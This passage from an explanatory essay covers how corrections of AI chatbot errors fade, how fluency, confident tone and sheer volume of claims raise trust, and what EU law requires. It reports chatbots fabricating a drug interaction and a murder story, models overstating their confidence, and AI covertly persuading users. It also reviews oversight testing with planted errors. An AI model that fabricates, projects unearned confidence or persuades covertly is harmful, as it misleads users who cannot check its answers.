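- **Certain at first but no longer at the end.** Belief fell just as sharply and then climbed. After a month it was back to about where it had started. After a week it was still somewhat lower, unless the correction had given only the true version of the headline.
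- **Never certain.** Belief changed little or soon recovered. When the correction had given only the true version, people ended up believing the false headline more than they had at the start.

The last result resembles the backfire effect, but it occurred only for corrections that people did not confidently recognise. Every type of correction lowered belief on average.

The most durable type of correction showed the false headline again, marked as false, followed by the true version. People recognised these corrections best, and their belief in the false headlines was lowest after both a week and a month. Marking the headline as false without giving the true version worked about as well at first, but much of the benefit disappeared within a month. The combined correction was on screen for 16 seconds, twice as long as the others, which may explain part of its advantage.

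Memory for the correction may also matter less than these patterns suggest, because the researchers could not assign people to remember or forget. Some participants may have found a headline implausible and inferred that it had been corrected, in which case low belief produced the apparent memory. Indeed, after a month, participants were more likely than in the first session to feel certain of corrections they had never seen.

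Swire-Thompson and colleagues had earlier found the same link, over a month, between forgetting corrections and believing the false claims again, but their study has the same weakness. The comparison of correction types is stronger evidence because Wahlheim and colleagues randomly assigned headlines to each type, and the type people remembered best also kept belief lowest. But memory doesn't fully explain how well corrections work. People recognised corrections that gave only the true version better than those that only marked the false one, yet the true-version corrections lowered belief less in the same session. Wahlheim and colleagues suggest that some people remembered seeing the true version but mistook it for confirmation of what they had read before.

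## Whether more fluent and authoritative output makes correction harder

The chatbot that misinformed Irene wrote four clear sentences. A newer model would probably write more smoothly, sound more like a doctor and be wrong less often. These changes have different effects on correction, though people tend to treat them as one when they worry that AI is becoming more authoritative. Smoother prose mainly makes an error harder to notice. A confident, expert tone does that too, and may also make users slower to accept a correction. Higher accuracy leaves fewer errors to correct, but it gives users less reason to look for the ones that remain.

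### Smoother prose

The psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on white and some in yellow on white, which is harder to read. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true.

*Illusory implications* gives two explanations for why people come to believe statements they have seen before. The first is that people believe any idea as soon as they entertain it, and can only disbelieve it afterwards. The second is that they notice how easily they took the idea in and treat that ease as a sign of truth. Better prose should increase belief if the second explanation is right, but if the first is right, it should have hardly any effect on readers who would have understood the text anyway.

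Clear prose used to be some evidence of knowledge, because writing clearly about a subject like drug interactions took effort. With a language model, it takes almost none, whatever the content. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a "Fluency Trap", in which readers keep trusting fluent text as if it still took effort to write. In an experiment, 81 people could not tell fluent fabrications from true text. They gave the fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. This result alone doesn't show that clumsier fabrications would have been easier to spot.

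Readability can also make it harder to notice what a text has lost from its source. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) raises this possibility for AI translation, where a version that reads well may be less faithful to the original. Someone who can't read the original can judge the translation only by how well it reads.

Further improvements in style probably won't make AI errors much harder to correct. Chatbots already wrote clear, grammatical English in 2022, so their style has little room to improve, and a company can make its corrections as easy to read as its errors.

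### A more confident tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of tone and length with 301 Americans. Participants read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

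The explanations conveyed little of the information about reliability contained in the model's internal confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would rate the right one higher about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing and about 75 to 78 for the model's internal confidence. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the wording and length of the explanations. People were much more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation of how two drugs interact would therefore have made Irene more confident without helping her tell whether it was right.

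Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at recognising doubtful answers in these cases, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. The models in this study are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but readers have presumably changed less than models have since then.

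Honest wording helps only if the model's confidence is well founded. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of four options when only one could be correct, so the ratings should have added up to 100 per cent. Depending on the method, the totals averaged 135 to 243 per cent when the researchers presented each option as the user's answer, and 198 to 315 per cent when they presented it as the model's own.

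People respond to more than tone. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants were more confident in a model's answers when it was right than when it was wrong, in all four versions of the experiment. Shaw and Nave found no such difference, perhaps because they had chosen wrong answers that feel right. But even a model's uncertainty may not protect users. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and was mostly wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the model was right but did not reliably raise it where the model was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

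The effect of tone on later steps is less clear. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) reports that readers prefer a confident source until something, such as an error, shows that its confidence was unwarranted. After that, they trust the source whose confidence matches its accuracy. A confident chatbot may therefore lose more trust than a hesitant one when users notice its errors. In the waterworks experiment, however, an accusation kept more influence after its retraction if readers already knew that it came from a reliable journalist. If an expert tone makes a chatbot seem similarly reliable, its errors may be harder to undo, but the experiment varied how the source was described, not its tone.

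### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Models have also largely stopped adding medical disclaimers to their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it contained an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models.

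The fall is real but smaller than it looks. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, so the starting figure could reflect one company's choices. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it is more useful to most patients than a reminder that a chatbot has no medical licence. They also used the models through a programming interface, so their figures leave out any notice an app always shows beside the chat. They report a similar fall for answers about medical images, from 19.6 to 1.05 per cent. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, which added disclaimers to at least a quarter of its answers about each type of image.

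Losing disclaimers would have made little difference to Irene, because even GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in only 0.3 per cent of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, compared with 81 per cent of its answers about mental health.

Among the models that interpreted images, the more accurate ones included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues see this as a safety concern and want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. But accuracy and disclaimers both changed over time, so one need not have caused the other. A general disclaimer would probably achieve little, judging by Spearing and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT's. Losing a statement such as "I am not sure about this interaction" would be worse, because Steyvers and colleagues showed that readers respond to such wording. Sharma and colleagues did not count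 such statements.

ChatGPT's health answers have recently become shorter, which in one respect makes them less likely to inspire unearned confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a test made up of health conversations. Answers from the larger of the two models introduced in August averaged 1,514 characters, down from 1,922 for the previous model, and scored higher. On a version of the test for clinicians, the answers became slightly longer.

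### Persuasion by volume

An answer can also seem authoritative because it contains so much. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. An AI or a human then argued for it in a text chat that typically lasted about 15 minutes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

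The AI's advantage did not come from sounding more certain. It used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for such wording did not reduce its advantage. But its replies were longer, averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had been coached against it.

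Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it.

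A comparison of 13 groups can't prove that the number of claims was the cause, since conversations with more claims also differed in other ways. If the number of claims was the cause, the hardest step for the user may be undoing the inferences they drew from them. Correcting one claim leaves dozens of others in place, and the user's new opinion may depend on any of them. A pharmacist at a busy counter doesn't have time to rebut them one by one, but another AI can, as the correcting model did in the conspiracy studies.

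People seldom have such conversations unless someone arranges them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a field experiment in which covert arguments about universal basic income changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. A single openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21 points.

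The main obstacle was getting the subject into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of users in the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested questions to the app, and by the end 60 per cent had. If the arguments affected only those users, the average effect on them was about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.6), still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the chatbot could mention the policy only in passing, at most once per relevant session.

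In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The participants' attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a group that received a balanced account, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

These results make covert political persuasion by chatbot look less dangerous than laboratory studies suggest. They are less reassuring about errors in answers that users, like Irene, asked for.

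### Higher accuracy and less checking

Newer models make fewer factual errors. On three sets of difficult prompts, OpenAI found that the larger of its August models made roughly 60 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant had already made 52.5 per cent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. If the two reductions compound, about a fifth of the original errors remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial fall for the September model, measured on conversations in which users had flagged errors.

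OpenAI chose these prompts because they were hard, and it warns that the results do not reflect error rates in everyday use. It tested an earlier model, GPT-5.2, on prompts representative of real conversations. The website Aigazine reports that 5.8 per cent of responses in that test contained at least one major error.

Other tests produce much higher figures. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports another test, in which major models failed to answer 57 per cent of financial questions correctly. These figures depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error, so no single error rate describes a chatbot.

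The model that gives the most correct answers can also give more wrong ones than a competitor. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of hard factual questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most correctly, 68 per cent. Its net score of 46, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong and left the rest unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer questions correctly, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 4 per cent of the time. Gemini may be safer for a user who can't check the answers, because "I don't know" leaves no error to correct.

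When errors become rarer, people have less reason to look for them. Suppose checking an answer takes one unit of effort, always reveals any error, and saves 20 units when it finds one. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, each check saves two units on average and is worth the effort. If 2 per cent are wrong, it saves only 0.4 units, less than the effort it takes. A sensible user would then stop checking, except when an error would do more harm.

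Users who keep checking may also get worse at it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as an AI becomes more accurate. If developers remove the obvious errors first, the remaining ones may be harder to recognise. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most simple slips but missed most errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot.

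High accuracy can give users a good reason to reject a true correction. Suppose Irene's pharmacist is right about drug interactions 95 per cent of the time, and the chatbot 90 per cent. If their errors are independent and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the pharmacist is right is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68 per cent. If the chatbot's accuracy rises to 98 per cent, that probability falls to 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28 per cent. Irene should then believe the chatbot, unless the pharmacist can explain what it got wrong. She would be right more often overall, but harder to correct when the chatbot was wrong.

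### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how higher accuracy and weaker vigilance could balance out. The numbers are invented. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the share of errors that users notice, and *c* the share of an error's influence that a correction removes. Assume that users get a correction for every error they notice and for no others. Then:

errors kept per answer = *e*(1 − *dc*)

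An error that has lost 80 per cent of its influence counts as a fifth of an error. In every row of the table, *c* is 80 per cent.

| | Answers wrong (per cent) | Errors noticed (per cent) | Share of errors kept (per cent) | Errors kept per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 60 | 52 | 5.2 |
| Much better model, less checking | 2 | 20 | 84 | 1.7 |
| Much better model, no checking | 2 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 |
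| Slightly better model, less checking | 7 | 20 | 84 | 5.9 |

Users keep 84 per cent of the much better model's errors, compared with 52 per cent of the original model's, but it makes so few that they end up with about a third as many per answer. Even if they stopped checking altogether, they would keep fewer errors than with the original model. In the last row, the model improves by only 30 per cent, but users relax their checking as much as they did for the much better one, so more errors get through than before.

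Users can't keep more errors than the model makes. If a new model makes fewer errors per answer than users kept with the old one, they will keep fewer errors even if they stop checking entirely. With the older model in the table, any improvement that cuts errors by more than 48 per cent meets this condition. If users had noticed only 20 per cent of errors to begin with, a cut of more than 16 per cent would be enough, because they would have been correcting few errors anyway.

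The total number of errors kept also depends on how many questions people ask. In the table, the much better model reduces errors kept per answer by a factor of 3.1 (5.2 divided by 1.68), so the total would still rise if people asked more than 3.1 times as many questions. In a similar example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency makes mistakes half as often but receives three times as many applications because of AI, so it approves 50 per cent more harmful ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, but use could triple without that number tripling if each person asked more questions. More use also brings more correct answers, so a larger total of errors doesn't mean that people are worse informed overall.

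None of the model's inputs is known for ordinary use. Companies publish error rates for selected prompts, and in experiments people have noticed anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent of errors. The share of an error's influence that a correction removes varies just as widely, but affects the result less. Use would have to grow about 4.1-fold to cancel the gain if *c* were 40 per cent, and 2.5-fold if corrections worked perfectly. The model also counts all errors as equally harmful, but people may well bring more serious questions to a chatbot they have learned to trust.

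The biggest unknown is how quickly *d* falls as *e* falls. Anthis and colleagues varied how often people saw an AI tool fail, but measured what they would pay to use it, not how many of its errors they missed. Researchers could give people versions of the same chatbot with different error rates and count the errors they miss. But at an error rate of 2 per cent, each participant would have to read about 50 answers to encounter one error, so the experiment would need many participants willing to read that much.

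## What the law could require besides a vigilant user

In the correction experiments, the researchers always delivered the correction themselves, but nobody had that job in Irene's case. If a newspaper reports a false drug interaction, it can print a correction, and its readers have some chance of seeing it. The chatbot's answer existed only in Irene's chat, so no pharmacist, journalist or regulator could find it and ask for a correction.

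Only the company behind the chatbot had both a copy of the answer and a way to reach her. It may later have discovered, from complaints or its own tests, that its model invented drug interactions. None of the rules described so far would have required it to tell her. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what overseers can do, Article 50 concerns whether people know they are dealing with AI, and neither covers an answer that turns out to be false.

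### Accuracy rights in data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. It also gives people the right to demand the correction of false data about themselves.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, of Trondheim, Norway, invoked this principle after asking ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model.

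The complaint was still pending in late November 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the case, and the last update on noyb's page dates from June 2025. An older complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, was also still pending in October 2026, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority decided after some months that it was not solely responsible for the case, and that an Irish complaints unit took up the case in January 2025.

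Fines have not lasted either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI in March. The fine had been Europe's only final GDPR decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch. Regulators have achieved more through pressure. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks. These changes did not include telling users when an earlier answer was wrong.

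The ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, reported in May 2024 that companies must tell users explicitly that generated text may be "biased or made up", as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. But it found such measures "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. One of its concerns was that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The law firm William Fry adds that OpenAI has to prove that its measures work.

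This is nearly the opposite of the ruling in *Walters*, where the judge counted repeated warnings as part of OpenAI's reasonable care. But the taskforce's views were preliminary, and the two noyb complaints that could test them are still open.

OpenAI may also be able to argue that the GDPR does not apply to invented statements. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen suggests that whether such a statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. If regulators accept that test, companies could argue that a disclaimer makes their chatbots' answers look less like fact, much as OpenAI did in *Walters*. That would be hard to argue in Holmen's case, because the answer mixed the invented murders with details that resembled his real life.

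Even if noyb wins, the decision will protect the person described but not the readers who were misled. ChatGPT has already stopped repeating the false story about Holmen. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb attributes this to an update that lets the chatbot search the web for information about people, but fears the claim remains inside the model. A neighbour who asked about Holmen before the update may still believe he killed his children. Irene has even less protection, because the false claim she read was about two medicines and contained nobody's personal data.

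Article 19 of the GDPR comes closest to a duty to tell the reader about an error. An organisation that corrects or erases personal data at someone's request must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Holmen's neighbour would arguably be entitled to this notice, and OpenAI might still have the chat. But Global Relay reports that when OpenAI can't correct false data, it suggests that people ask for erasure instead. A notice that OpenAI had erased something about Holmen would not tell the neighbour what was true.

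Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, could apply to errors like Irene's. ChatGPT faces additional obligations under the Act, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Act's extra duties for the largest services mainly require them to assess and reduce risks across the whole service. These duties could push OpenAI to reduce ChatGPT's medical errors, but they are unlikely to make it contact people who have already read one.

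### When the error has spread to other texts

A correction to the original answer may come too late if the error has already spread. Irene could have posted her warning on a patients' forum, where another chatbot might find and repeat it. Liu (2026) simulated this kind of circulation in *When Generated Information Returns*. Four language models wrote short articles over five rounds, using a mix of true and false accounts of 12 facts. From the third round, some writers also received articles from the previous round, while others received outside material of the same length.

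In the last round, 92 of the 96 articles by models that had read earlier articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 by models that had not. But fewer of them endorsed the claim (14 compared with 22), and they often presented it as something other people were saying.

Liu then edited the false details out of some earlier articles. One had stated that most community posts placed a NASA briefing in Houston, although it took place in Washington. Liu changed this to "place it in one location". A model that received the edited article still wrote that most posts placed the event in Houston. In one run, 36 of 48 new articles repeated a false claim without rejecting it, the same number as when the models received the unedited versions.

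The models could find the error without the edited articles because their other material still contained it, with false accounts outnumbering true ones six to two. Liu could also make suitable edits for only 17 of the 30 combinations of fact and model, so nothing had changed in many of the comparisons. No people took part, so the study does not show what readers would have believed. It does show that correcting one copy of an error may achieve little while other copies still circulate. Liu suggests keeping records that connect each text to its sources and each rewrite to the material behind it, which would make the other copies easier to find.

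### Telling users about known errors

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a company that recalls a dangerous product must directly notify every affected customer it can identify. Lawmakers could require something similar for dangerous false answers from chatbots. If a company confirmed that its chatbot had invented an interaction between two drugs, it would have to search its stored chats for that claim and send a correction to everyone who had received it.

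The message could follow the format whose corrections lasted best in the experiments, which marks the false sentence as false and then gives the right information. It should also prompt Irene to reconsider what she did because of the answer, such as cancelling her appointment and warning her sister.

The main objection is that companies would send too many warnings, many of them wrong. Suppose a company uses software to recheck 1,000 old answers, of which 20 are false. The software catches 16 of these but also flags 5 per cent of the 980 correct answers, which is 49. Only 16 of the 65 resulting notices, about a quarter, would be right, and the rest would be warnings about correct answers. In the deepfake experiments, a mistaken warning substantially reduced the influence of a genuine video. A duty to notify should therefore begin only when a competent person has confirmed the error and it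 could do serious harm. Users would then get few false alarms, but they would never hear about most errors.

If a company's duty depends on what it knows, the company has a reason not to look for errors. Lawmakers would have to combine that duty with a requirement to test the chatbot regularly on subjects such as medicines.

Another drawback is the loss of privacy. To find Irene, the company would have to keep her questions about her health and search through them. A notice about an HIV drug could also appear on a tablet the whole family uses. People could choose whether to receive corrections, but those who declined, deleted their chats or used the chatbot without an account would get none.

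### Keeping records of what came from AI

People often forget which ideas they got from a chatbot, so a record could help them when they learn that the chatbot was unreliable. Chat histories already provide such a record, but they only help people who think to check them, and Irene did not think to check hers in June.

Records are more useful to organisations. If a benefits office discovers that its AI system misreads a certain kind of payslip, a good log lets it find and reopen every decision that relied on a payslip of that kind. The log needs to show which outputs staff used as well as which outputs the system produced, because staff may have put the AI's conclusions into their own words.

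Logs can also provide evidence about the people who are supposed to check the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest experts could look at time stamps for signs of inattention. An overseer who approved a 20-page file in four seconds cannot have read it. Time stamps would not reveal subtler failures, since the people who checked emissions figures spent about as long on wrong ones as on right ones. Detailed logs also let employers monitor staff closely, and they create another store of sensitive information about the people in the files.

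### What Article 14 leaves out

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14 places the duty to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias on the provider, which supplies the system, although the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but much of the rest is up to the deployer, including the workload, the training and the choice of overseers. The Act does require deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That provision doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible to read a similar duty into it.

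Laux and Ruschemeier think that awareness is too narrow a goal. Giving overseers fewer cases per day might prevent more mistakes than a leaflet about automation bias, even though it would not make anyone more aware of the bias. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple requirement to give notice. Even training may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output and still did worse when given flawed recommendations.

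The duty is also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision cannot prove that an overseer relied too much on the machine. Sometimes the right decision is in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises to select women at at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent. An overseer who looks at the candidates may still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. An inspector would find it hard to tell whether this overseer had missed an error.

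The duty may not apply to some systems. An exception in the Act lets a provider decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for instance because it only supports an assessment a person has already made. Overseers can also rely too much on such a system.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would let the requirements change as the evidence does. It would also leave companies some room to choose the studies that suit them, because the research on what reduces automation bias is far from settled.

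The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), written by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists twelve mistaken assumptions behind oversight rules. Two are about the technology: that a system will operate only in expected conditions, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three are about the overseers: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

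The other seven assumptions are about how people and machines work together. People wrongly assume that automation does not influence human judgment, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, and that overseers have both the authority to disagree with the system and the means to override it. They also wrongly assume that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The table gives the TechDispatch's examples for four of the twelve.

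| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Overseers have the means to override the system | In Poland, job advisers could overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. They had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited it. |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choice of antidepressants less accurate. |
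| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments. Many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it. |
| Overseers have the right intentions | In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many officials processed automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. |

The supervisor's staff chose these cases because oversight failed in them, so the cases don't show how often it fails. But they support Laux and Ruschemeier's argument, because teaching the Polish advisers, the cancer doctors or the Australian officials about automation bias would not have given them more time, better tools or different managers.

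### Recording a judgment before seeing the output

A deployer can change the order of the work instead. The European Union's TechDispatch suggests that overseers could record their own decision before they see the system's, if the task is not urgent. Some hospitals already encourage this in their procedures for AI-assisted radiology. Radiologists who must commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's have to look carefully at the image.

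The recorded judgments would also help to detect automation bias. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. This figure alone does not show whether the officers agreed after thinking for themselves or deferred to the system without thinking. Their judgments from before they saw the recommendations would have shown the difference. Suppose a radiologist was right at first about 40 images that the AI got wrong, then switched to the AI's answer on 14 of them. The AI's influence would have turned 35 per cent of those correct judgments into errors. Such figures would supply the repeated observations that Laux and Ruschemeier say are usually needed to establish a bias.

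There is less evidence that the method prevents errors. The TechDispatch states that it can help, but recommends that auditors check whether it does. In the experiment with tissue images, people who had first practised the task alone still copied the AI's mistakes, though they had not judged the same images beforehand. Committing to an answer may also make people too attached to it, as happened to the students who explained a rule about firefighters in writing. A doctor who has to justify a first diagnosis in writing might reject good advice from the AI, so it may be safer to record only the diagnosis.

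The method also takes some of the time the AI was supposed to save. It would not have helped Irene, who asked the chatbot because she had no answer of her own.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

Airport security services test their X-ray screeners by inserting images of fictional threats into real scans. The screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. The TechDispatch presents this as a model for keeping overseers of AI alert when real errors are rare.

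*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists, which take less effort, with empirical tests of what overseers catch. An inspector with a checklist might confirm that there is a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, but an overseer who never catches an error could still pass. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice its errors and override them correctly.

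Planted errors also give chatbot users the quick feedback they otherwise lack. In the puzzle experiments, such feedback combined with pay made people better at rejecting wrong answers.

Good tests are expensive. If an employer plants 25 errors and the staff catch half, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Narrowing that range to 40 to 60 per cent takes about 100 planted errors. A large bank can spread them over hundreds of employees, but a small firm with one recruiter can't. Langer and colleagues add that the tests require expertise in psychology or related fields, that results from one workplace may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. The researchers suggest testing where a checklist leaves doubts.

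A company that chooses its own planted errors can choose easy ones, such as the simple slips that most people caught in the emissions figures. An independent body should therefore choose the errors and base them on mistakes the system has made. The employer must also make sure a planted error never decides a real person's application.

The tests must include correct outputs too, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every error. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that pressure to avoid automation bias could make people discount good advice. Those harmed would include applicants and patients whom the system had judged correctly.

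Companies could plant false medical answers in volunteers' chats, correct the errors straight afterwards, and publish the share that the volunteers missed. Regulators would then know how far they can expect users to protect themselves from a particular chatbot's errors. The tests would need volunteers because some ordinary users would believe the false answers and act on them before anyone corrected them.

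### Accuracy duties and liability

A duty to make fewer errors would protect even people who never check an answer. The TechDispatch similarly warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system for automated decisions. A law could limit a chatbot's rate of serious errors on an independent test, such as one on drug interactions.

The easiest way to pass such a test is to refuse to answer. A chatbot that never discussed drug interactions would have spared Irene her mistake, but it would also fail to warn someone about to take a truly dangerous combination. A fair test would have to count unnecessary refusals as well as errors. Companies might also train their models for the test, so its questions would have to change often and resemble what people ask.

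Liability gives companies a reason to prevent errors that no test covers. The Canadian tribunal and the Munich court both held companies responsible for false statements that a user could have checked. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It counts software as a product and bars companies from using their terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

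The directive may still not cover a chatbot's false answer, because its preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021, under the old directive, that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. A false answer about tablets seems much like that advice, though a court could also treat it as a software malfunction.

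Even liability that no disclaimer can remove depends on someone noticing the error. If Irene's sister stopped her blood-pressure tablets and had a stroke months later, the family might never connect the stroke with a chatbot's answer to Irene. Even if they did, they would have to prove that the answer caused it. Companies would therefore seldom pay for errors that users absorb and never discover.

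Broad liability could also deprive users of a useful tool, as the judge in *Walters* warned. A narrower rule would avoid this by making a company liable for serious harm from a specific error that it had confirmed and then failed to correct or report to the people who had received it. This would encourage companies to send correction notices promptly, but only if they also had a duty to test their chatbots. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by never confirming an error.
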